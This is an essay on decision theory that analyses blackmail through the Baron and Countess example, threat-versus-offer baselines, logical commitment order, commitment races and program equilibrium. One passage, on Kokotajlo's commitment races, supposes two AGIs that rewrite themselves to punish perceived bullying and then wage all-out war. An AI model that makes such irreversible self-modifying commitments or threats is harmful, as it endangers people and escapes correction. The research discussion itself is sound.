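Schwarz can still stipulate a blackmailer who misreads the victim in only one case in ten million. Refusal is then the better policy, but the rare victim who is misread loses everything to save a dollar. Parfit's threat-ignorer with the coconut is in the same position.

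### Judging acts or judging policies

Elsewhere, Schwarz groups functional decision theory with other theories, such as Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, that recommend an act if agents who do well are disposed to perform it. He first discusses a milder proposal, which he says Wolfgang Spohn endorses, that people should bind themselves in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem even if they don't know whether they will ever face it.

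Even if a disposition is good to have, it takes a further argument to show that acting on it is good. A commenter under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* argued that unless cultivating a disposition removes the later choice, the agent still needs a reason to act on it when the time comes. It isn't clear why that reason should depend on having cultivated the disposition earlier. Yudkowsky made a related objection to Fisher's theory. If an agent can step back and judge its dispositions, it can also step back again and judge its dispositions to choose dispositions, and he saw no reason to stop at the first step.

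He therefore wanted a theory that applies directly to the choice at hand. On his account, the Countess refuses because the Baron's forecast depends on the output she is producing now, not because she once resolved to refuse. This is still a judgment about her present choice, but it counts a consequence that causal decision theory leaves out. The disagreement with Schwarz is then about whether a past forecast can count as depending on her choice.

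A commenter on the same post objected that the theory assumes the answer it is meant to support. It stipulates that when the agent imagines a different output in one place, the output also changes everywhere else the same computation runs. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem reject that inference. The commenter added that the objection matters more when the two computations are only roughly alike. The case for refusal is therefore strongest when the Baron runs the Countess's actual code, and much weaker when he guesses from her character.

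The Countess can also justify refusing without claiming anything about what her choice affects. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent that does what its creator would have wanted. The creator imagines a table listing the best response to every input the agent might receive, and the agent tries to work out the entry for its present input. If the Countess's designer filled in the table before any Baron read it, and expected responsive threateners, the entry for "the Baron demands payment" would be "refuse". But the Countess now knows that a Baron has threatened her, which the designer didn't know, and someone who judges acts will ask why she should follow a choice made without that information.

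Supporters of refusal don't all answer this in the same way. Yudkowsky said that an agent following his timeless theory, as he had worked it out by 2009, would keep the $100 in counterfactual mugging, because once it knows that the coin landed heads, it gives the tails case almost no weight. An agent following the updateless theory still gives the tails case its original weight. So even after the Baron's letter has arrived, an updateless Countess gives full weight to the outcomes in which her refusal keeps him silent.

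One commenter suspected that much of this disagreement was about the word "rational", which some people use for choosing the best available act and others for being the kind of agent that does best. The distinction makes little difference to a designer who submits a program before anyone has read it, because Parfit's reasoning and Yudkowsky's both favor the refuser against responsive threateners. It matters more to a Countess who is deciding how to answer the Baron's letter. She can save herself 90 by paying, but if her program is one that pays at this point, the Baron already learned that by running it.

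## How to tell a threat from an offer

In the comments under *The Blackmail Equation*, Yudkowsky shortened his advice from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* to "respond to offers, not to threats" and called it the most likely resolution. A designer can't write a program that follows this rule without a test that distinguishes threats from offers.

A threat and an offer can be worded the same way. Suppose a vase is worth 60 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and the owner won't sell it for less than 90. "If you pay me 90, I will give you the vase" has the same form as "if you pay me 10, I will keep quiet about the affair". A buyer who ignores every proposal of this form is safe from a responsive Baron, but she also misses a purchase that would have left her 10 better off and the seller 30 better off.

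Comparing what happens if the target pays with what happens if they refuse doesn't distinguish a threat from an offer either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because both sides do better if the target pays than if the threat is carried out. Payment leaves the Countess 90 better off than exposure would, and the Baron 110 better off. Nesov wrote in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* that without some further distinction, refraining from harm looks like generosity, a "charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

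A commenter there, Larks, added a harder case. A child is drowning in a pond, and a bystander tells an onlooker that he will pull the child out only if she gives him $1,000. Larks felt this was blackmail, although the bystander is only threatening to do nothing.

### What would have happened without the proposal

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without it. The proposal is a threat if it leaves the target worse off than the baseline whether she complies or refuses. In the classic treatment of this idea, his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick calls a proposal a threat if it makes the consequences of an action worse for the recipient than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events.

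*Coercive Offers* gives a more exact version, which Steiner proposed in 1975. Let *a* be how well the recipient does if she complies, *b* how well she does if she doesn't, and *n* how well she would have done if nobody had made the proposal. The proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*, and a mixture that Steiner called a "throffer" if *a* > *n* > *b*. The Countess has *a* = −10, *b* = −100 and *n* = 0, so she faces a threat. The buyer has *a* = 10 and *b* = *n* = 0, so she has received an offer. *Coercive Offers* objects that a proposal can be an offer even when *b* > *a*. A bid of one dollar for a house is still an offer, even though the owner would do worse by accepting it.

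The drowning child case is harder because people disagree about *n*. Suppose the onlooker values a free rescue at 0, a paid rescue at −1,000 and the child's death at −1,000,000. The bystander's proposal to her is an offer if he would otherwise have walked past (*n* = −1,000,000) and a threat if he would otherwise have jumped in (*n* = 0).

Nozick saw that what normally happens and what ought to happen can be different baselines for judging a proposal. In one example, an owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does, promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave has a right to. In another, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 says he will now do so only if the addict also performs some disagreeable task. *Power conferring legal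 rules as coercive offers?* criticizes Nozick for switching from the moral baseline in the slave's case to the normal one in the addict's. Both proposals then count as threats, and in each case he uses the baseline the recipient would prefer.

Harry Frankfurt thought normal practice was too unstable to use. According to a lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), he gave the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead. If subtracting the bystander means imagining the pond without him, the child drowns in the baseline, so the bystander's demand for $1,000 is an offer.

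A moral baseline also has difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* says that throwing someone overboard violates their rights, but raises the question of whether refusing an easy rescue does too. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, some defenders of a moral baseline would count overall welfare as well as rights, which would make it easier to condemn someone who refuses the rescue.

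Even the Baron's demand is hard to classify as a threat if the moral baseline consists only of rights. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) notes that people think it should be a crime to demand money for keeping a celebrity's secret, even though the blackmailer may be legally free to sell that information. If the Baron is free to talk about his own affair, exposing it doesn't take away anything the Countess had a right to.

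Nesov raised a more basic question, which applies to any baseline. Once the Baron's demand has arrived, the Countess knows she isn't in the world without it. Why should she compare her options with that unreal world rather than some other one? Nesov would have preferred to get his internet connection free from the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, but he didn't conclude from this that his provider was blackmailing him.

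One commenter answered that a known policy of refusing can prevent the demand from being made, but can't bring about free internet. A company has no reason to serve someone who will never pay. The commenter wanted the trader to choose him, but wanted the blackmailer to choose someone else.

### Whether the harm would cost the proposer something

A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* gives a second test, taken from Parfit. A threat is a declaration that one will respond to another person's action in a way that would make both of them worse off. The Baron's threat fits this definition because exposure would leave each of them worse off by 100.

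The seller example shows that this test also needs a baseline. The seller could sell the vase for 80 and gain 20, but he says he will keep it unless he gets 90. If he keeps it, he and the buyer are both worse off than if they had traded at 80, so his refusal counts as a threat. But neither is worse off than if they had never met. If the vase were worth 90 to him, turning down 80 would not leave him worse off by either comparison.

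By this test, whether the bystander is making a threat depends on his feelings. He is if the child's death would haunt him, but not if he would only be glad to stay dry. A commenter under Nesov's post described someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave a particular car alone. Almost everyone would call that blackmail, even though the bomber would rather blow up the car.

The cost test can also conflict with ordinary judgments in commercial cases. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, a builder agrees to make a customer a car for £100, and the contract doesn't specify the color. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, and the customer much prefers black. Suppose the builder says he will use green unless she pays extra. Using green would cost him £149 more than using black, so this is a threat under the cost test, even though the contract allows it.

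A similar case comes up in the comments on *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a later post by Armstrong. A dominant retailer turns down a supplier's price of $10.50, although finding another supplier will cost it at least $11, because it wants a reputation for driving hard bargains. Armstrong considered this closer to extortion, since a small supplier with only one possible customer has to sell or go out of business. Another commenter thought refusing wouldn't hurt the retailer as long as it could find an adequate replacement.

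### How the proposer treats someone who never responds

A third test, from another comment under Nesov's post, depends on what the proposer would do if he didn't think incentives could influence the target. A responsive Baron would keep quiet, so his demand is a threat. The seller would keep his vase, leaving the buyer with nothing, so his proposal is an offer. A bystander's request for $1,000 to save the child is a threat if he would have saved the child anyway, but an offer if he cares nothing for children.

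Someone objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" isn't a well-defined agent. Nesov added that an agent might be unresponsive because it always gives away $1,000, which would change the comparison. With readable code, a designer can resolve the ambiguity by choosing a specific program to test against, as the selective payer does with the refuser.

The same check extends to trade. A target's program could run the proposer's program against a refuser, check the refuser's outcome, and accept a proposal only if accepting leaves the target better off than the refuser. It would turn down the responsive Baron, since −10 is worse than the refuser's 0, and buy the vase, since 10 is better than 0. It would pay the heartless bystander but refuse the kind one, who would then save the child for free. It would also pay a stubborn threatener, because a refuser would lose 100.

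| | Baron | Seller who wants 90 | Bystander who wants $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: what normally happens | Threat | Offer | Threat if bystanders normally help |
| Baseline: what ought to happen | Unclear if he may tell | Offer | Threat if rescue is a duty |
| Cost of carrying it out | Threat | Threat if he could gain by selling for less | Threat if walking away would hurt him |
| Treatment of a refuser | Threat if he is responsive | Offer | Threat if he would help anyway |

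Suppose a newspaper would pay the Baron 150 for the story. Exposure would then leave him 50 better off, and he would sell the story even if he knew the Countess would never pay. Under the refuser test, his demand for money now counts as an offer. Calling it an offer sounds wrong, but treating it as one makes sense for the Countess, because refusing won't keep him quiet and any payment between 50 and 100 is better for both of them than publication.

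The refuser test works less well when other people are watching. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship*, Armstrong describes an extorter with twenty targets, who may want one of them to resist so that he can punish that one and frighten the other nineteen. He would harm even a known refuser, so his demand isn't a threat under the test, although he does the harm only to make threats work. Criminal law is similar in some ways. One commenter asked whether refusing threats meant ignoring the law, since imprisoning him was surely not the default. But a state may jail even people it can't deter, partly as a warning to others, and the test then implies that they should obey the law.

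### Did anyone have a working procedure?

Participants in the 2010 discussion disagreed about whether any decision procedure already followed Yudkowsky's rule. One said that nobody had an algorithm that reliably responded to offers and not to threats. Another replied that they did have an algorithm for this, but not a decision theory. The algorithm was to respond to offers and not to threats when dealing with rational agents who know everything relevant about each other, because that works best. The commenter admitted that extending this to uncertain situations was complicated and probably beyond them.

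That algorithm still leaves "offers" and "threats" undefined. The target could define them by simulating the proposer against an agent that refuses, provided both programs are fully readable and the simulation finishes. This doesn't work if the target can only guess how the proposer treats agents that refuse.

Nesov doubted that any simple property separates threats from offers. He suspected that people feel they are being blackmailed when some mental process they don't understand has already inclined them not to cooperate. He later guessed that an agent is being blackmailed when its best action is the one that makes its own situation as unlikely as possible. Another participant objected that this definition also fits a blackmailer with a nuclear weapon, who commits to a disaster to make that disaster unlikely.

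Another proposal in that discussion took as its baseline the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In a game with only one equilibrium, a player who makes a believable threat is "too pushy" if the other player's best response leaves the threatener better off than in equilibrium and the other player worse off. For example, if only one player in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma has the destructive move, both get 1 in equilibrium, but a threat to use it gives that player 6 and the other 0. The commenter had no answer for games with several equilibria, such as bargaining over the vase, where any price between 60 and 100 can be an equilibrium.

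### The same inequalities with a different default

Armstrong later wrote down formal conditions in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter can leave the default in place or make a threat. The victim can then surrender or resist, and if she resists, he can carry out the threat or drop it. Armstrong's conditions are these:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
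- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than dropping it, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The Baron meets all four conditions for extortion. The seller meets only the first if the default is no sale, but he meets all four if the default is a sale at 80, which would give each side 20. Paying 90 is then worse than the default for the buyer, no sale is worse than the default for both, and keeping the vase costs the seller the 20 he could have had by accepting 80.

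Armstrong stresses that whether something counts as a threat or an offer depends mostly on the choice of default, and that this is why people argue over the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States did in Turkey. If two people trade food and water and will both die without a deal, the default could be death or the smallest trade that keeps both alive.

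He also gives the example of a photographer who sells a couple the pictures of their affair. This looks like blackmail, but it seems less like it if the couple happened to be in the background of another shot and the photographer is charging a reasonable fee to suppress it. The case becomes unclear again if the photographer spends his time where such couples meet, or if only photographers who do so can stay in business.

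A default can settle who has behaved badly without settling what the target should do. Armstrong notes that an extorter may be demanding fair treatment, and that many civil rights boycotts would count as extortion under some defaults. The slave owner's proposal is outrageous on any decent moral baseline, but if the owner would beat a slave who never bargained, refusing doesn't spare the slave anything. The onlooker at the pond can condemn a heartless bystander and still pay him, because the child will drown if she doesn't.

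Refusal makes strategic sense when being known to refuse would have led to something better. This doesn't settle how much of the gain from a trade to insist on, which is a separate problem of fair division. It also gives proposers a reason to change themselves. The commenter who suggested the refuser test pointed out that an agent could make itself sadistic, so that it would do the harm anyway and its threats would pass as offers. He considered the reply that the agent wouldn't have done this unless it expected its targets to respond to incentives. If so, the target should run the test on the agent's program as it was before the change, and needs a way to decide how far back to go.

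## Who has committed first when each can predict the other

The question of how far back to look also applies to commitments. People who would pay and people who would refuse can agree that whichever of the Baron and the Countess committed first has the advantage, but they disagree about what "first" means when each program can predict the other.

### "Who precommits first wins"

When a reader of *The Blackmail Equation* asked what stopped the Countess from committing in advance never to pay, another commenter answered, "Who precommits first wins." On this view, a commitment she makes after the Baron's is worthless. If commitments are public, a Countess who receives a threat can infer that she didn't commit in time.

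The next commenter replied that there is no "first" in precommitting. An agent's source code already fixes what it will do in every situation, so nothing changes when it "decides" to refuse. The agent can only find out what its code does, or let others know.

Suppose the Baron binds himself on Monday, and the Countess first thinks about blackmail on Tuesday, when his letter arrives. If he runs her program on the letter before binding himself, he knows on Monday how she will respond, and binds himself because of it. His decision then depends on hers, even though hers comes later. *Logical order* is the order in which decisions depend on one another through prediction or code reading.

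Defenders of "first wins" pointed out that a program can edit its own code and run the new version, so an agent may lack a policy at 10 a.m. and have it at 11 a.m. But the 10 a.m. program makes that edit, so a Baron who had read that program could have foreseen it.

The disagreement narrowed when someone raised counterfactual mugging, the puzzle in which a predictor asks for $100 after a coin lands heads. One defender said it wouldn't matter if the coin had landed a thousand years ago, before the agent committed to anything, because only the time at which he learned about the mugging mattered. He then restated the rule to say that a party wins if it can make the other learn of its commitment before the other has committed. Committing early gives no advantage in itself, but learning of the other party's commitment makes it look sensible to give way just this once. An agent that wouldn't give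 way even then was in effect already committed.

Under the restated rule, committing early helps only against an agent that adapts to what it learns. The rule also gives no answer when two programs read each other at the same moment.

### Ordering agents by who can simulate whom

Dai had proposed an answer in 2009, in the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He had just conceded to Yudkowsky that timeless agents can't be analyzed by working backwards from the last move in time, so he suggested ordering their decisions by which agent can simulate the other. Suppose A has trustworthy information about B's code and either enough computing power to run it or reliable shortcuts for analyzing it, while B can't do the same to A. Then B comes logically first, which means B can treat A's decision as depending on its own, while A has to take B's decision as given.

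When only one agent can predict the other, the predictable agent has the advantage because it has committed first. If the Baron can simulate the Countess and she can't simulate him, he will adapt to whatever her program does, so she should refuse to pay. If only she can simulate him, she adapts to his program and pays.

This makes a lack of computing power useful. Yudkowsky objected that A can always leave some of its power unused, so having more shouldn't hurt it. If an agent regrets having more power or knowledge, he takes this as a sure sign that its decision theory is flawed. Dai answered that holding back may not work, because similar opponents may decide to hold back too, or may distrust an agent they can't simulate. But if an agent really is weak, and its opponent knows it, the advantage seems real. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners" and wanted to know why it would be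 a reasonable result.

Dai also found a case in which one agent's greater power to predict the other hurts both. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second can compute the first's move exactly. After computing it, the second player no longer has any reason to think that the first player's choice is correlated with its own, so it defects. The first player foresees this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of the 5 they would each get by cooperating. Another participant asked why the second player would run the full simulation, since it can prove general facts about a program without doing so. Dai replied that in his formulation the player has no choice, because the part of the agent that does the mathematics determines how thoroughly to simulate, and his theory treated that part as a black box.

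Coming logically second can be an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who can predict the other wins, and a general gains by knowing the enemy's plan while hiding his own. Dai agreed with these examples and also considered a rock-paper-scissors tournament between programs with readable code, no random numbers and exactly equal computing time. Each program could start from an arbitrary number, scramble it repeatedly until its time had nearly run out, and choose its move from the result. Neither could then finish simulating the other, so neither would come logically second.

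In blackmail, each side wants the other to foresee what it will do, which favors simple programs. In a comment under Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), jessicata described agents that commit "early in logical time" when doing so benefits them, so that even predictors with little computing power can predict their policy. A program that always refuses is easy to predict in this way, but so is a program that always threatens, so simplicity alone doesn't give the Countess an advantage.

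Both players want to be logically first, which Yudkowsky took as strong evidence that neither will be and that no fixed order can be the answer. He thought the players were competing over which decision depends on which, and that computing power was irrelevant because a timeless agent needs very little of it when the structure of the problem is simple. He suggested that the players might randomize, as they do in games where both must move at once, but he hadn't developed the idea. He said that his theory's incompleteness about logical ordering was "the real key issue here".

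### The mayor and the crime boss

Another version of the problem adds hypnosis that nobody can break. A newly elected mayor with dark secrets is hypnotized on a livestream never to give in to blackmail, and would-be blackmailers give up. Soon every new mayor does the same. Before the next one takes office, the local crime boss sends him a video in which the boss is hypnotized to blackmail the new mayor, even if the mayor has been hypnotized too. If the mayor pays, the boss gains 20 and the mayor loses 10. If he refuses, the boss loses 1 and the mayor loses 100.

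The boss acted first in time, but only because he could predict what the mayor would do. The mayor might answer that he will behave as though he had resolved long ago to ignore such videos. The boss can reply that he had resolved to ignore that resolution, and each side can answer the other's next resolution in the same way.

Writing the two as programs makes it easier to see what happens:

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result |
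|---|---|---|
| Threaten only if the mayor would pay | Refuse anyone who threatens on that condition | No threat |
| Always threaten | Pay anyone who threatens without conditions | Threat and payment |
| Always threaten | Always refuse | Threat and refusal |
| Run the mayor's program, and threaten if it pays | Run the boss's program, and refuse if refusing would keep him silent | Neither program finishes |

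The last row is the endless loop that Armstrong warned about. Sensible agents would notice the loop and stop, but they could stop in different ways.

The selective payer, which pays only stubborn threateners, finishes its computation by running the threatener against a refuser. A threatener's designer can use a similar shortcut by writing a program that runs the target against a stubborn threatener and makes a binding threat if the target pays. When these two programs meet, the selective payer refuses because its test shows that the threatener would stay silent against a refuser. The threatener makes its threat because its test shows that the selective payer would pay a stubborn threatener. Both programs finish and both tests give correct answers, but with the Baron's payoffs the result is (−100, −100).

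According to one argument based on cases like these, no abstract rule can favor the refuser over the threatener, because "threaten" and "pay" are only labels for the programs' outputs. If a proof that commitments protect targets used only facts about which program responds to which, swapping the labels would turn it into a proof that commitments protect threateners. On this view, two equally advanced agents would recognize the symmetry and look for a compromise. If each could blackmail the other, they might agree to exchange favors instead. If only one could, the compromise might be for the stronger side to carry out half of its possible blackmail, though even the person who suggested this disliked it.

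A common objection is that the two commitments differ in kind, because refusing blackmail prevents threats from working, while the boss has committed to threatening people on whom threats don't work. This assumes that the mayor's refusal is already fixed. If the boss's threat is fixed instead, the mayor has committed to refusing someone whom refusal doesn't deter.

The swap ignores the payoffs, though, and they can break the symmetry. Suppose each side must choose between standing firm and giving way without knowing what the other will do. The Baron should stand firm only if he is more than 91% sure that the Countess will give way. She gets −10 for certain if she pays. If she refuses, she gets 0 when he gives way and −100 when he doesn't, so she should stand firm only if she is more than 90% sure that he will give way. Their positions are almost equal, but those of the mayor and the crime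 boss are not. The mayor's threshold is also 90%, while the crime boss's is below 5% because he loses only 1 if his threat fails, so the payoffs favor him. They would favor the target if carrying out the threat hurt the threatener enough.

A rule that always favors the target of blackmail has to distinguish threats from other demands. That requires a baseline or a test of the kind used to separate threats from offers, and agents can't get one just by reading each other's code.

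### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) is about what happens when agents know that committing first gives them an advantage. Agents that choose only by expected consequences give in to credible threats, but they also make threats whenever they expect them to work, so each gains by committing before the others do. Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order of events in an agent's own subjective timeline, rather than by the clock. Each agent learns about the others along its timeline, and at any point it gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far. This is close to the restated rule from 2010.

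Agents risk committing before they have thought enough. As a group they would do better to learn more first, but each has an incentive to hurry. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences think briefly about game theory, and each rewrites itself to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

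The two standards can clash in a simple division problem. Suppose A and B can share 100 units, but A has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so A gets about 33 and B about 67. If A has committed to the first standard and B to the second, A insists on 50 and B on 67. These demands add up to more than 100, so they can't both be met, and each side believes the other is bullying it.

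Kokotajlo argues that even agents this capable may not avoid the problem, because the pressure to be early makes them commit before they have worked out the better commitment. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he could not truly bind himself. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but software can make a devastating commitment just by changing its code. He described his claims as strong but weakly held.

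Yudkowsky answered that commitment races happen only between agents that react foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He used the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6. He accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by asking for more. He would accept a demand for $9 with a probability just below 5/9. He isn't looking for ways to hurt the other player. His response depends only on the size of the demand, so it doesn't matter how early the other player committed to it.

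Against someone who won't go below $6, the policy gets him $4 about five times in six, an average of about $3.33, when he could have had $4 every time. He accepts this loss so that people who foresee his policy don't make such demands.

Martín Soto questioned whether they would respond in that way. The other player could also try to shape incentives, by checking what Yudkowsky considers fair and punishing him in proportion to how far that is from their own idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's best response would then be to adopt their standard. Soto sees a basic trade-off between responding well to others and getting others to respond well to you. Which is better depends on what an agent believes about the agents it will meet. An agent that expects most others to simulate it and adapt has good reason to be stubborn.

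Yudkowsky denied that very intelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. If an opponent did play that way, he said, he would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent was. Soto replied that refusing also hurts the one who refuses, who loses the dollar, and asked why most very intelligent agents should share Yudkowsky's sense of how to play.

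Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) examines when a policy of fair demands solves the problem. The policy works if almost every capable agent adopts it and they agree on what is fair, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. But you aren't choosing your policy in response to theirs, because you don't want them to exploit you, and they may reason the same way. They may expect many agents to accept an unconditional demand, and so demand more.

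DiGiovanni thinks updateless choice does not end the race either. It can help an agent avoid careless commitments, such as one made only because the agent had never considered another fair way to divide things. But if two updateless agents both refuse to adapt to what they learn about each other's demands, they are back in a game of chicken where both drivers choose at once. Suppose that, before reading any code, the Baron is 95% sure the Countess will give way, and she is 95% sure he will. He expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from standing firm, compared with 0 from staying silent. She expects −5 from standing firm, compared with −10 from paying. So both stand firm, which is sensible given their beliefs, and each loses 100.

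Yudkowsky proposed a way to limit the damage when two agents disagree about fairness. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of others that are worse for both sides but relatively more generous to the opponent. They settle where the two series meet. They do worse than if they had agreed immediately, but they avoid a fight, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni agrees that these are good properties but points out that an agent may refuse to take part. If it expects the other side to back down anyway, it may worry that making a fight less damaging would encourage the other side to demand more. The other side could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved without the procedure.

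DiGiovanni thinks the best approach may be to put safeguards in place that make failed bargaining less destructive, then leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable future systems. The most promising candidates for these safeguards are *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off however the bargaining would have gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, posted a research agenda on them in April 2026.

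Kokotajlo accepted much of Yudkowsky's reply. He agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle commitments well, but he wasn't confident that people would build such agents. Designers might use a standard decision theory that tells agents to adapt to whatever others have already committed to, or an agent might pick up that habit early in its development. He added that stubbornness benefits an agent that expects to meet mostly others that give way, but it leads to damaging fights if many of them resist exploitation. An agent that never gives in can't be exploited through threats, he said, though it may still suffer if others committed to harming it before they knew that it never gives in.

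Dai doubted that a good solution existed even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others had become stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory. Dai thought that perhaps every agent would just try to win the race as cleverly as it could, with some trading and cooperation along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't resolve a basic structural problem. He had been describing properties that a solution should have, and didn't claim to have derived one from first principles.

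## What the mathematics of program games proves

In a program game, both designers submit their programs at the same moment, so the dispute over who commits first doesn't arise. The remaining question is which pairs of programs are equilibria, and mathematics can answer it. For the Baron and the Countess, some equilibria end in payment and others in refusal.

### Tennenholtz's theorem

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and illustrated it with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With Dai's payoffs (5 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 6 for the defector and 0 for the other), players who can't read each other's code both defect. In Tennenholtz's example, both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The texts match,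 so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 5.

The same construction works in every finite game. Tennenholtz defines each player's *threat point* as the best result the player can still get when all the others do whatever hurts that player most. He then takes any outcome the players could produce, with or without randomizing their actions, that gives everyone at least their threat point. He constructs a program that contains each player's part in that outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. The program plays its player's part if every other program's text matches its own, and punishes any player whose text differs. A deviator gets no more than their threat point, so nobody gains by deviating.

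Economists call results like this *folk theorems*. The familiar ones are about repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds. Programs that read each other's code can punish a deviation even in a game with a single round.

The theorem covers much more than fair cooperation. In AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies program games, gives an example in which one player in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With Dai's payoffs, they get 3 and 5.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because the other's program always defects against any text except the agreed one, so the first player would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. This is close to extortion, and it relies on the same kind of punishment as mutual cooperation does.

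### Payment and refusal are both stable

In the blackmail game, the Baron's program returns "stay silent" or "reveal", and the Countess's returns "pay" or "don't pay". His threat is the part of his program that reveals the affair if hers doesn't pay. He has no separate step for stating his demand.

The worst she can do to him is refuse to pay, and he can still get 0 by staying silent. He can hurt her most by revealing the affair, in which case she does best by not paying and gets −100. The theorem therefore covers every outcome that gives him at least 0 and her at least −100.

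Let *p* be the probability that she pays and *r* the probability that he reveals. He expects 10*p* − 100*r*, and she expects −10*p* − 100*r*. His expected payoff is at least 0 only if *r* is at most *p*/10, and in that case her expected loss is at most 20. The expected payoffs (his, hers) that meet this condition form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, −10) and (0, −20).

The first corner is refusal and the second is payment. At the third, she always pays and he still reveals the affair one time in ten. She accepts this because his program would reveal it for certain if she submitted any other program. This is an equilibrium even though it hurts her without benefiting him, since he gets 0.

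Tennenholtz's players can only randomize independently. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for two-player games that also covers players who coordinate their actions, for instance by watching the same coin. This adds outcomes in some games. For example, two friends who want to meet and to alternate fairly between two cafés need a shared coin to avoid ending up in different ones. A shared coin adds nothing to the triangle, because payment and exposure each change the payoffs by a fixed amount whatever the other player does. Private coins therefore produce the same average payoffs as a shared one.

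The triangle also depends on the price being fixed at 10. If the Countess could pay any amount, every payment up to 100 would be stable, since she would still do no worse than her threat point.

Refusal is simpler to achieve than payment, though. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two fixed actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then two programs that always take those actions form a program equilibrium. Silence is best for the Baron whatever the Countess does, and not paying is best for her whatever he does. So a program that is always silent and a program that never pays are in equilibrium without reading each other's code. Payment can be stable only if his program reacts to hers, because otherwise she could save 10 by not paying.

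### The selective payer and the refuser

The earlier pairings of threateners and targets give the same result. A responsive threatener and a refuser are in equilibrium, because no program can get the Baron more than 0 from a refuser and the Countess can't do better than 0 against anyone. A stubborn threatener and a selective payer are also in equilibrium, because 10 is the most the Baron can get in this game and no target can do better than −10 against a stubborn threatener.

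The other two pairings of these four programs are unstable. A refuser paired with a stubborn threatener would have saved 90 by being a selective payer, and a responsive threatener paired with a selective payer would have gained 10 by being stubborn.

Against these two threateners, the selective payer never does worse than the refuser and sometimes does better, so it *weakly dominates* the refuser. Game theorists often advise players to rule out dominated strategies. But suppose the Countess's designer follows that advice and the Baron's designer expects it. He then submits a stubborn threatener, and the Countess pays and ends up with −10, although there is an equilibrium in which her designer submits the refuser and she gets 0. Dominance compares her possible programs against a fixed threatener, but the Baron's designer chooses the threatener based on which program he expects her designer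 to submit.

Even a small chance that she will refuse can deter him from submitting a stubborn program. If he thinks her program is a refuser with probability *q* and a selective payer otherwise, a stubborn program gets him 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average. This is less than the 0 he gets from a responsive one if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The Countess's designer could therefore choose between the two programs at random, submitting a selective payer with probability up to 10/11, without giving him a reason to be stubborn.

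The selective payer also loses its advantage against the threatener from the mayor's example that makes a binding threat to any target that would pay a stubborn threatener. This is the *probing threatener* in the table, which lists the Baron's payoff first.

| | Refuser | Selective payer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive threatener | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Stubborn threatener | (−100, −100) | (10, −10) |
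| Probing threatener | (0, 0) | (−100, −100) |

The probing threatener leaves the refuser alone, because the refuser wouldn't pay a stubborn threatener either. But it threatens the selective payer, which refuses, and both sides lose 100. A threatener can be written to treat any particular target program as badly as its designer likes, so no target program is best against every threatener.

### Programs that look at behavior

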